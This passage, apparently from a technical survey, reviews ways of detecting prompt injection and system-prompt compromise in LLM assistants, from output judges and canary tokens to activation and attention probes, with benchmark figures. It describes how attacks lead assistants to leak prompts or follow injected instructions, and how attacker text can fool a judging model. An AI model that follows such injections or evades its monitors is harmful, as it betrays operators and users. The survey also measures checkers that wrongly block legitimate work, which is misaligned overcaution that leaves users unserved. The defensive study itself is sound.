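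DynaGuard tested its 8-billion-parameter guard model on IFEval, a collection of tasks with instructions that a program can verify. Ministral-8B attempted 541 tasks and failed to follow the instructions in 232. Given each task's instructions as the policy, the guard model caught 157 of the failures (68%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct responses (13.9%). The test involved no attacker, but a judge looking for a compromised system prompt has to recognise the same kind of error, a fluent response that ignores an instruction.

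Newer guard models can also identify which rule the response broke, which would help the bank's staff decide whether an alarm matters. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, the larger model in *AdaGuard* (2026) gave the right verdict in 88.4% of cases and listed exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.2%.

A guard model's errors may be mostly of one kind. PolicyGuard-4B, the guard model in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), made 1,091 errors in 12,000 cases. About 985 of them (90.3%) were missed violations, and the rest were false alarms. When it checked a web agent's proposed actions before they were carried out, it blocked 72% of those that broke the policy. The share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, so in most tasks the agent still either broke the policy or didn't finish.

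A judge that blocks actions can also obstruct legitimate work. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports tests of a policy checker that examined each tool call proposed by Claude Opus 4.8. Under attack, the agent failed in 42 of 149 cases (28.19%) without the checker and 37 of 146 (25.34%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Its score on harmless tasks dropped much more, from 92.62% to 84.76%. A version of the checker without a checklist of requirements for each tool blocked fewer legitimate calls but stopped slightly fewer attacks.

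One problem is that system prompts are ambiguous. The bank's prompt permits questions about accounts, cards, payments and loans. A question about whether inflation will affect a loan is probably allowed, but a request for help with a household budget may not be. Two employees could disagree about the second case, so the judge's verdict on it means little. The loosely written sales-agent templates that Kaya and colleagues found on public websites would give a judge even fewer clear rules to apply. An operator using a three-way check should first rewrite the system prompt as rules that two people would apply the same way.

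A program can check some rules without a judge. If the assistant must get a customer's confirmation before blocking a card, the program can search the log for a confirmation that comes before the action. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a monitor. It stopped every violation in its tests and raised no alarm on 50 harmless dialogues in each case study. The perfect detection follows from the design, because the researchers assume that the monitor receives an exact record of what the agent did. The absence of false alarms is less conclusive, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of dialogues would still have about a one in thirteen chance of making no errors on 50. Such programs also cannot check rules that depend on interpretation, such as whether a paragraph counts as banking advice.

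### Checking an agent against the user's task

Some checks that resemble the three-way version leave out the system prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal. A language model checks whether each tool call serves that goal before the agent makes it, and whether the returned data is related to the request afterward. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to look it up and also wire money to an unknown recipient. The guardrail stops the transfer. It does not flag refusals or merely inefficient actions, so it avoids one of the gap detector's main sources of false alarms.

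OpenAI tested several models in this role on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action or result.

| Judge | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 4.0 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 5.9 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 98.6% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0% | 1.2 s |

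The last row shows that AUROC can be misleading. GPT-4.1-nano ranked most attacks above most harmless conversations, yet it caught no attacks at the stricter threshold. A 1% false-positive rate allows only five false alarms among the 500 harmless conversations, and the model may have given its highest score to more than five of those conversations.

The other scores are excellent, but the examples are easy. In one, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also retrieves bank account details. A changed e-mail recipient, as in Shi and colleagues' example, would be much harder to spot. The guardrail would also miss the poem, because the customer wanted one and the assistant called no tool.

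Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, add written rules and the material that the agent had read. Their method first looks for the passages that most influenced an action, then asks a language model whether those passages contain an injection:

$$C^* = \text{Attribute}(I_u, C, a_t), \qquad \text{verdict} = \text{Monitor}(C^*, I_u, a_t, R).$$

Here $I_u$ is the user's task, $C$ is everything the agent has retrieved, $C^*$ is the selected part of $C$, $a_t$ is the agent's latest action or answer, and $R$ is the set of rules.

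The program selects it using attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. It finds the run of ten tokens with the highest average weight and keeps that run with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, or 630 tokens at most. If the agent's model is closed, another model can supply the weights, but they then show what influenced that model rather than the agent.

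The rules define what counts as an injection, such as a request for something beyond the user's task. They also list exceptions, including instructions the agent needs in order to complete the task and instructions from a source the user named. If the assistant helping the customer with the lost card had read a web page containing a passage with instructions to promote the investment site, the monitor would receive that passage, the customer's question and the response.

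| Test | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With AgentWatcher | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | With AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, two kinds of attack | 22% and 22% | 1% and 0% | 73% | 71% |
| InjecAgent, two kinds of attack | 24% and 28% | 4% and 1% | Not measured | Not measured |
| WASP, a web-browsing test | 31% | 2% | 99% | 99% |
| Six collections of long documents | 11–89% | 0–6% | 25–100% | 25–99% |

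The last two columns are the study's closest measure of a false-positive rate, because a false alarm stops the agent before it finishes a harmless task. Performance fell by two percentage points on AgentDojo and by at most one on the document collections. On AgentDyn, where harmless material often contains instructions, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one false alarm there, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the agent read a genuine e-mail from a friend asking for a light bulb. The monitor flagged the friend's request as an attack.

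When GPT-4o-mini wrote new rules from 100 training examples, the agent completed 65% of harmless AgentDojo tasks instead of 71%, with almost no change in successful attacks. The monitor did about as well on AgentDojo when it received all the retrieved material instead of selected passages. On a set of programming tasks, however, 10% of one kind of attack succeeded without the selection, compared with 3% with it.

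AgentWatcher judges the retrieved text more than the response. Its prompt instructs the monitor to report an injection even if the agent ignored it, so an alarm does not prove a compromise. The monitor treats extra work in an answer as a sign of an injection, but it does not receive the bank's system prompt and checks only retrieved material for attacks. It would therefore not flag a poem that a customer requested directly.

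### Comparing tasks before any answer exists

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, take the opposite approach. They compare the system prompt with the user prompt and ignore the response, arguing that models' outputs vary too much to provide reliable criteria. A language model carries out three steps:

1. Summarise each task in the system prompt and in the user prompt in two to five words.
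2. Label each user task as related or unrelated to the system prompt's tasks.
3. Flag the message if it contains an unrelated task.

For the bank's assistant, the program would flag "write a poem" before the assistant responded, because the request is unrelated to "answer banking questions". But it would also flag an innocent customer's request for a pancake recipe, even if the assistant was about to decline. An alarm means that someone asked for something outside the assistant's scope, not necessarily that the system prompt has been compromised.

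The third step needs care when a system prompt lists several tasks. The paper's simplified prompt flags a message if any two tasks are unrelated, so it could flag a question about cards because the question has nothing to do with loans. The paper's algorithm is more sensible because it flags only a task that is unrelated to all the others.

The error rates below are for two versions of the tool on three benchmarks: the earlier DataSentinel-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark, and AgentDojo.

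| Test | GPT-4.1-mini: false-positive rate | GPT-4.1-mini: attacks missed | GPT-5-mini: false-positive rate | GPT-5-mini: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel-Bench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptSleuth-Bench | 14.46% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| AgentDojo | 2.85% | 5.30% | 2.40% | 3.40% |

GPT-4.1-mini raised many false alarms on PromptSleuth-Bench because it mistook text inside the user's data for tasks. GPT-5-mini summarised more accurately and almost eliminated the problem. Asking for an explanation with each verdict did not help. In a smaller experiment, it raised the share of attacks that GPT-4.1-mini missed from zero to 14.9%.

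Many attacks in PromptSleuth-Bench inject a task plainly unrelated to the user's, such as printing a fixed word in the middle of a translation. AgentDojo is harder because the attacker's task can be almost the same as the user's. Wang, Zhang and Gu give the example of booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one, which both become "book hotel" in a short summary. They recommend more precise system prompts, but a prompt with only "help with travel" permits either booking. The tool could tell which booking was right if it compared what the agent did with the user's own request.

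### Auditing the answer without a judge

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that checks the response with measurements that take less computation. It is for chatbots that look up documents before answering, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The first layer screens the user's message, the second labels each part of the model's input by source and scans the retrieved documents, and the third audits the response before the user sees it.

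The audit blocks a response if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the response and the system prompt is at least 0.85, which suggests a leak. It also blocks responses that contain harmful content or phrases in which the model acknowledges new instructions. The audit then compares the response with a reference answer that the operator saved when launching the chatbot. If the cosine distance between the two exceeds 0.40, it sends the response to a person for review.

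The reference answer stands in for the system prompt as an example of compliant behaviour. This might work if the chatbot always answers similarly. But the bank chatbot's compliant answer about mortgages could differ from a saved answer about lost cards as much as a poem does. One reference answer for each permitted topic would probably work better.

The researchers tested the framework on a customer-support chatbot, using three language models, 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries.

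| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Screening the user's message only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Auditing the response only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The audit was the best single layer, but these figures have problems. The first layer checks the user's message before the other layers act, so any harmless query it blocks should also count as a false positive for the full framework. The full framework's false-positive rate should therefore be at least 5.1%, not 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the improvement to the second layer leaving fewer injections for the audit to handle, but harmless queries contain no injections. The attack counts are also inconsistent, since the listed sources add up to 2,240 while the dataset table has 2,840.

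Their scoring also favours the audit, because the audit blocks responses using the same two tests that define a successful attack. An attempt to extract the system prompt counts as successful if the response's similarity to that prompt is at least 0.85, and an attempt to elicit harmful content counts if the model Llama Guard 2 classifies the response as unsafe. The audit should therefore stop most attacks that would be scored as successful, whether or not it would stop other leaks and harmful answers.

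Of the 32 attacks that got through all three layers, seven produced responses too close to the reference answer to trigger a review. Another five spanned several messages. The rest got past the first layer by using new wording or past the second by using subtle suggestions in documents.

None of these four tools performs the complete three-way check. The last column below is an inference from their designs.

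| Tool | What it compares | Reported time per check | Would it catch the bank's poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guardrail | User's goal with tool calls and results | 1.5 s with the default model | No |
| AgentWatcher | User's task, retrieved text and response with written rules | 8.2 s | No |
| PromptSleuth | System prompt with user prompt | 1.8 s with GPT-4.1-mini | Yes, but it would also flag the request if the assistant declined |
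| Layered framework | Response with system prompt and reference answer, after two other layers | 0.06 s for all three layers | Possibly, if the poem is far enough from the reference |

Most of PromptSleuth's delay came from calling a model at all, since even a trivial question took 1.5 seconds. AgentWatcher's delay is harder to accept in a conversation, and Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions. The bank could check any response that would block a card or send a message before acting on it, and check ordinary answers after customers receive them. These later checks would not protect the first customer affected, but they could reveal a compromise before it reached many others.

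### Markers in the system prompt

A planted marker can replace some of the judge's checks. A canary token is a random string that the operator puts in the system prompt. If it appears in a response, the model has revealed at least part of its instructions. A reference key is a value in the system prompt that the assistant should return when the operator's software asks for it. A wrong answer suggests that the assistant has dropped the instructions that contained the key.

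Chan, Yip and Esmradi (2024), in *Detection and Defense Against Prominent Attacks on Preconditioned LLM-Integrated Virtual Assistants*, tested a 12-digit reference key. Their scenario was a shop kiosk where one visitor attacks the assistant and the next receives the corrupted answers. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its system prompt limited it to questions about Xbox consoles. It could repeat the key before the attack, but not after the researchers got it to adopt an unrestricted persona.

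The key worked in all five attempts, but five is very few. A method that works only 55% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding five times in a row. Chan and colleagues did not measure how often an uncompromised assistant would fail to recite the key. They also noted that an attacker who asks for the key first can restore it after the attack. A model can also keep the key while breaking another rule. For example, the bank's assistant might write the poem and then recite its key correctly.

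Known-answer detection applies the same logic to suspicious text. The operator gives a model the text with an instruction whose correct result is known, and treats failure to follow the instruction as a sign of injection. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Gu, the method raised no false alarms on the middle level of PromptSleuth-Bench but missed every attack.

Canary tokens did equally poorly at first. Gakh and Bahsi tested the canaries in Vigil and in another open-source tool, Rebuff, on the same 11,000 system-prompt leaks they had used to test Vigil's similarity scanner. Vigil's canary caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any of the eleven groups.

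Both tools put the token at the start of the system prompt, between special characters. The model revealed the instructions but left out the token, apparently because it did not treat the token as part of them. Moving Vigil's token to the middle of the prompt made no difference. Gakh and Bahsi then changed Rebuff's version to tell the model that the token was a secret to include only when someone asked for its instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the group.

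The improved canary therefore depends on the model following one more instruction. Searching each response for passages from the system prompt would avoid this dependence and catch leaks where the model omits the token. An attacker can defeat either method by asking for the instructions in an encoded or rearranged form. LeakGauge, a more recent leak detector, does not need to find a planted string. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), it achieved an AUROC of 0.990 on familiar kinds of attack against the model GLM-5.2, and 0.972 on the hardest test set.

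Markers can also go into the material that a model reads. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) uses small planted instructions with recognisable answers to test whether models obey text they should only process. For example, a model translating a document should translate a planted question, so if the answer appears in the output, the model carried out the instruction. The bank could run such tests on its assistant regularly, but they would measure how susceptible it is to an attack, not reveal one in progress.

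A canary detects leaks and little else. It does not flag a response in which the assistant writes a poem or recommends the investment site, because neither response needs to contain any of the system prompt.

### Text aimed at the judge

An attacker's text can also manipulate a judge that reads it. Rebuff includes a judge that reads the user prompt and scores how malicious it looks. Gakh and Bahsi found that, with GPT-4o as the judge and an optimised threshold, it caught 86.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. With GPT-3.5, it caught 91.4% but flagged half of the harmless prompts. Some of the attacks made GPT-3.5 recite its instructions instead of giving a score.

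They then added text that imitated the layout of the judge's input, which led the judge to score a harmless decoy instead of the attack. The attack still succeeded against the main model. Using a better judge, GPT-4o, did not solve the problem, because the software pasted the user's text into a layout that the user could imitate.

AgentWatcher resisted similar tricks better. Wang, Zou and colleagues surrounded their injections with messages to the monitor, such as a false definition of prompt injection. On the programming tasks, 9% of the attacks with the false definition succeeded, compared with 22% without a monitor. Two automated methods that searched for wording to fool both models succeeded 8% and 6% of the time. Wang, Zou and colleagues attribute this resistance to the clear markers around untrusted text, although an attacker who imitated those markers still succeeded 7% of the time.

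Where possible, it is safer to withhold the attacker's text from the judge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose judge received the transcript without the injected text. The organisers could remove that text because they knew what it was. An operator doesn't know this, but can leave out all retrieved material, as Google's user instruction classifier does.

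Direct injection is harder to handle this way because the attacker's text is the user prompt. For the bank's rule about topics, the judge could work without seeing the user prompt, since the system prompt and the poem are enough to show a violation. The attacker could then get deceptive text to the judge only by making the assistant write it in its response. But a translation bot's judge needs the user prompt to check whether the response is a translation of it. An operator could first check the response against the system prompt alone, then add the user prompt only for rules that depend on it.

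### When the system prompt itself has changed

A judge given a tampered system prompt will mark responses that follow the attacker's instructions as compliant. If the altered prompt tells the bank's assistant to promote the investment site, the judge might even flag an honest answer that leaves out the advertisement.

The remedy is to give the judge a trusted copy of the system prompt, stored where someone who can edit the live settings cannot change it. The bank might keep it under a separate account and require two employees to approve each new version. The judge would then compare the advertisement with the original rules and, if they exclude it, find a violation.

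Chan and colleagues used a second model, Llama-2-70b, to compare the prompts themselves. When they replaced all of the Xbox assistant's instructions with those of a marketing writer, the model rated the two texts 4 out of 5 for how unrelated they were. But a single line added to a long prompt might barely change the rating. An exact comparison by an ordinary program would catch the line and needs very little computation. If the live prompt includes a date or a customer's name, the program should compare the template before the software fills in those details.

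The bank needs both comparisons. Comparing the stored prompt with the trusted copy can reveal an edit before any customer sees its effects, but it would miss a forged system message like those accepted by some of the plugins Kaya and colleagues studied. A judge with the trusted copy could still detect that the response breaks the bank's rules. Neither comparison helps against the marketplace prompts Pham and Le describe, which were poisoned before anyone approved them.

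## Comparing the model's internal activity before and after an attack

An attack that stays on topic can pass most checks of the text, so some researchers look for it inside the model. They measure the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for every token at each layer. In this section, a feature is a pattern in those activations, whereas earlier it mostly meant a property of a text, such as its topic or length. One example is how far the activations point in a direction associated with requests outside the assistant's scope.

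Most studies in this section compare two parts of the model's input, or the model's state before and after it reads something, and they finish before the model starts responding. None compares features of the user prompt directly with features of the response. They are relevant because they also try to detect when a model starts following someone else's instructions, and some can detect attacks that barely change the prompt-response gap.

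### Who can read the activations

An operator has to either run the model and record its activations or get them from the company that runs it. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama or Qwen can record them with ordinary software. A bank that rents a closed model only sends and receives text, so it cannot use these methods on that model. The model's owner can use them, as Anthropic does with the probe in its Constitutional Classifiers.

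In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to tell whether the latest tool result an agent received contained an injection. They then had Qwen3-8B read the records of agents that ran on other models. The probe did about as well as probes trained on those models' own activations. A bank that can't read the activations of the model it rents could therefore run Qwen3-8B and the probe beside it. The probe might detect an injection in a web page, but it couldn't show whether the rented model obeyed it.

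### TaskTracker: before and after the outside text

The clearest before-and-after comparison dates from 2024. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, describe TaskTracker, a tool for indirect injection. Suppose the customer with the lost card asks a question and the assistant fetches a web page to answer it. TaskTracker works as follows:

1. Run the model on the customer's question alone and record the activations at the last token.
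2. Run it on the question together with the web page and record them again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second.
4. Give the difference to a classifier trained on clean and poisoned pages.

For layer $l$, the difference is

$$\Delta_l = h_l\bigl(T(u,d)\bigr) - h_l\bigl(T(u)\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the user's task, $d$ is the outside text, $h_l$ gives the activations at the last token and $T$ is a template around the input. The template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the program takes its reading before the model can reply. A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B suggested that the template may be unnecessary.

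A page with no inserted task also changes the activations, so the classifier has to learn which changes indicate a new task. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting a second task into some of them. The inserted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test data contained malicious instructions, jailbreaks and programming requests, none of which appeared in the training data.

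On six models, from Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion, TaskTracker's linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.994 to 0.999 at the best layer tested, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, several languages and unusual encodings, the classifier for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial detector. Retraining TaskTracker on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

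These attacks were detectable even when they stayed on topic. In one test on the smaller Phi-3, the injected question concerned the same paragraph as the user's question, and the AUROC was still 0.999 at most layers. In a harder test, the clean examples contained the same questions, written into the paragraph as ordinary prose with phrases like "you may be wondering". The AUROC fell to about 0.6, close to guessing, at two early layers but stayed at 0.989 or above at the later layers. The later layers apparently distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that merely appears in a text, a difference that the distance between two embeddings would hardly reveal. A false memory that states a preference without giving an order might not leave this trace, but the study did not test one.

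The result is less informative about whether the model was compromised. GPT-4 judged which injected tasks the models had carried out, and the activations had moved about as far when the injection failed as when it succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they regard any instruction that reaches the model through data as a violation. In another experiment, however, the model's handling of instructions did seem to matter. They had Mixtral summarise 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions that the model should ignore. As they told it more firmly to ignore them, the average distance the activations moved fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text (0.55). So the signal seems to depend partly on how the model treats an instruction, even if it does not predict whether the model will obey. The researchers leave open what the activations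 capture.

TaskTracker also assumes that the user's prompt is trustworthy. If a bank customer demands a poem, the "before" measurement already includes that demand, and there is no outside text for an "after" measurement.

### PVDetector: a trace of the broken rule

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) studies this case in assistants with a narrow purpose, much like the bank's. Its main example, RecipeMaster, may discuss only recipes, and the attacker wants it to answer other questions.

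The method needs no examples of attacks. The operator collects 30 questions that the assistant should refuse and 30 that it should answer, pairs them at random and runs them through the model. At each layer, the average difference between the two kinds of question gives a direction,

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_l(x_i^{+}) - h_l(x_i^{-})\bigr),$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is a forbidden question, $x_i^{-}$ is a permitted one and $N$ is the number of pairs. The score of a new message $x$ at that layer measures how far its activations point that way:

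$$s_l(x) = \frac{h_l(x)\cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}.$$

PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that separate the two kinds of question at least as well as the final layer does. It flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that PVDetector would flag at most one of 100 permitted questions.

To interpret the directions, the researchers looked up which words each one makes the model more likely to produce. These words include "outside", "irrelevant" and "conflict", but also "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", so the directions probably reflect both that a question is out of scope and that the model is preparing to refuse it. A successful attack removes the refusal, so it could also lower the score. The researchers found that attacks did lower the score, but in the later layers it stayed well above the score for permitted questions.

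The tests of RecipeMaster covered three models and five kinds of attack. Three of the attacks were written by hand, and the other two added text found by an automated search for wording that would make the model open its response with an agreeable phrase. The last column gives the range across the five attacks and two sources of forbidden questions.

| Model | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Attacks that succeeded without a detector |
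|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.85% | 0% | 38–100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.68% | 0–0.33% | 3–100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.34% | 0% | 0.7–100% |

The attack success rates in the last column affect how to interpret the detection rates in the column before it. On the two Qwen models, the hand-written attacks succeeded in only 0.7% to 39% of cases. When an attack almost always fails, the model is about to refuse, so a detector can score perfectly by detecting the coming refusal. Llama provides better evidence because one hand-written attack succeeded at least 99% of the time and PVDetector still caught every instance. The automated attacks on Qwen also succeeded at least 97% of the time without escaping detection. However, the study counts any response that does not open with a stock refusal as a success, and these attacks were designed to avoid that opening.

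So the trace seems to survive a successful attack, at least on these small models. But it indicates a forbidden request rather than a compromise. An innocent customer who asks the bank's assistant for a pancake recipe would probably score even higher than an attacker, since attacks lower the score. The reported false-positive rate does not cover that customer, because the researchers measured it only on permitted questions that the assistant had answered. With the smaller Qwen model, leaving out the unanswered questions removed 21% of the permitted ones, quite possibly those that would also have been difficult for the detector.

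The directions are specific to the assistant they were taken from. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues took them from a travel planner and applied them to RecipeMaster on Llama, the detector missed 26.67% of one kind of attack. Most other combinations transferred much better, but it would still be better for the bank to collect its own 30 pairs, which is little work. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked and used a program to search for wording that would both fool the assistant and lower the score. On 50 questions, the detector caught every attack, and the harder the search pushed the score down, the less often the assistant complied.

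### AlignSentinel: harmful and legitimate instructions

Many legitimate inputs contain instructions. A customer may ask for a short answer in Spanish, and a grammar checker may send a writing assistant an instruction to simplify a sentence. A detector that looks for any instruction in the wrong place will flag these inputs. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with one that fits it, and those with no relevant instruction.

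Their classifier uses attention weights, which AgentWatcher also uses to identify the earlier text a model draws on. For direct injection, the classifier measures how strongly the tokens of the user prompt attend to the system prompt. For indirect injection, it measures how strongly the tokens of a tool's result attend to the user prompt. The researchers observed that this attention is weaker when the instructions conflict.

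Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights. For token $i$ of the input $x$ and token $j$ of the higher-ranking instruction $s$, let $z_{ij}$ be the list of weights from every head in every layer. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these lists,

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{ij},$$

and gives the average to a small neural network. In a message of 300 tokens, however, a conflict confined to five of them could vanish in the average. The second version passes each $z_{ij}$ through part of the network first and averages afterwards, and it generally did better.

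To test it, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write system prompts, user prompts and tool results for 80 assistants in eight fields, such as shopping and teaching. In each field, they trained on eight assistants and tested on the other two. The table gives the range of results across the eight fields for Qwen3-8B. Attention Tracker, an earlier detector, uses a few selected attention heads to measure how far attention shifts away from the trusted instruction, then compares the shift with a threshold.

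| Detector | Direct: false-positive rate | Direct: attacks missed | Indirect: false-positive rate | Indirect: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker's method, retrained | 4–33% | 9–40% | 1–37% | 10–39% |
| Attention Tracker | 0–2% | 49–95% | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| AlignSentinel, second version | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

TaskTracker's near-perfect scores dropped on a test that included legitimate instructions. The test did not quite match the task TaskTracker was built for, since half of the test consisted of direct injections.

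AlignSentinel's figures probably overstate its accuracy. Each field's direct test contained only about 140 conflicting messages, and GPT-4o wrote both those messages and the training examples. The paper's average error rates for the same model on indirect injection (1% false positives and 2% missed) are also too high to be averages of the field-by-field results. On IHEval, a separate test in which a system prompt may contain a single formatting rule, the second version missed 4% to 10% of conflicting user prompts, depending on the model. It made almost no errors on IHEval's tool results.

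Of the methods here, AlignSentinel comes closest to checking whether a customer's message contradicts the bank's rules, which PromptSleuth does using summaries of the text. Like PromptSleuth, it is limited because the class it assigns describes the instruction, not how the model responded to it.

Reading attention weights can also be slow, because fast versions of the attention calculation do not provide them and an operator has to switch to a slower one. In tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Attention Tracker took 1.59 seconds per message, while PVDetector, which uses only activations, took 0.11 seconds.

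### Injection present or injection successful

A web page can contain an injection that the model ignores. If the bank blocks the answer anyway, the customer with the lost card gets no help, although nothing had gone wrong with the assistant. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give this error its own rate. Ordinary false positives are alarms on clean inputs. Theirs is the share of unsuccessful attacks that a detector blocks:

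$$\text{FPR-S} = \frac{\text{failed attacks that the detector blocks}}{\text{all failed attacks}}.$$

A detector that perfectly recognises injections has an ordinary false-positive rate of 0% but an FPR-S of 100%. To lower its FPR-S, it has to predict whether the model will follow the injection.

BASIS makes both predictions from one measurement. For each attention head, it compares the attention that the last token of the input pays to the operator's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, with the attention it pays to the data, $S_{\text{data}}$:

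$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and 10% to the data, $\rho$ is 0.75. If an injection reverses those shares, $\rho$ falls to 0.25. One linear probe is trained on these ratios to predict whether the input contains an injection, and another to predict whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses only if both predictions are positive.

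*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an October 2026 paper by two researchers at the security company Operant AI, summarises the two probes' results on six models. The first probe told injected inputs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score was much worse at telling successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.707. The probe trained on outcomes reached 0.953 on that task.

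*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* then tests five other methods of detecting the same difference. It uses 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every input has a trusted task followed by outside text, so the layout could not reveal which inputs were attacks. GPT-5.6-luna judged each response twice, using different criteria, on whether the model had done what the attacker wanted. Unclear cases and disagreements went to a third judgement. Qwen followed 800 of the attacks and Gemma followed 569.

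None of the five methods was trained on these outcomes. PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the input, trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into words the model may be about to use, and here a classifier checks them for words such as "fake" and "injection". Role Confusion measures how much the outside text resembles a system message in the model's activations. The other two methods are Attention Tracker and the probe of Dong and colleagues. The table gives each method's AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, both compared with the same harmless inputs.

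| Method | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, while the other three were better at detecting successful ones. On Gemma, the J-lens ranked successful attacks barely better than chance.

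A single overall score hides all of this. If a share $q$ of the attacks succeeds, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{successful}} + (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{failed}}.$$

For Qwen, $q$ was 0.4, and the overall scores of Attention Tracker and PIShield were 0.794 and 0.793. These scores give an operator almost no basis for choosing between them, even though Attention Tracker is far better at catching the attacks that succeed. The overall scores also depend on the share of attacks that succeed. If only a tenth succeeded against a more resistant model and the separate scores stayed the same, PIShield would score 0.87 overall and Attention Tracker 0.72.

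The researchers suggest that the model can easily recognise and therefore reject blatant injections, so a method that measures recognition gives its highest scores to attacks that fail. A subtle injection may produce little recognition and still change the response. The model has to draw on the attacker's text to follow the injection, which is roughly what Attention Tracker measures.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also cites an earlier experiment that used the role measurements and fits this account. Injections that least resembled a user's message inside the model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% for those that most resembled one.

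Another possible explanation is that successful attacks are worded differently. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that present the embedded instruction as authoritative. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, so a detector could do well on Gemma partly by reacting to the added wording. But Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large on Qwen, where strengthened versions make up only 53 of 800 successes. The added wording therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although natural differences in length or style still might.

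The paper tests one layout and two mid-sized models, and it adapts some of the methods to this setup. For example, it applies Dong and colleagues' probe, which was trained on data from agents using tools, to single prompts.

Attention Tracker performed well here but missed 49% to 95% of direct injections in tests by Jia and colleagues, who used a fixed threshold and counted every conflicting instruction as an attack, whether or not the model followed it. These choices may explain the difference. A detector can rank attacks well and still miss them at a particular threshold, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1-nano showed.

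Attention Tracker also ranked failed attacks above harmless inputs more often than not, so a high score on successful attacks doesn't make it a detector of compromise. On Qwen, its average score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones. A threshold between the two would separate many cases, but the paper doesn't report error rates for such a threshold.

### Knowing and acting

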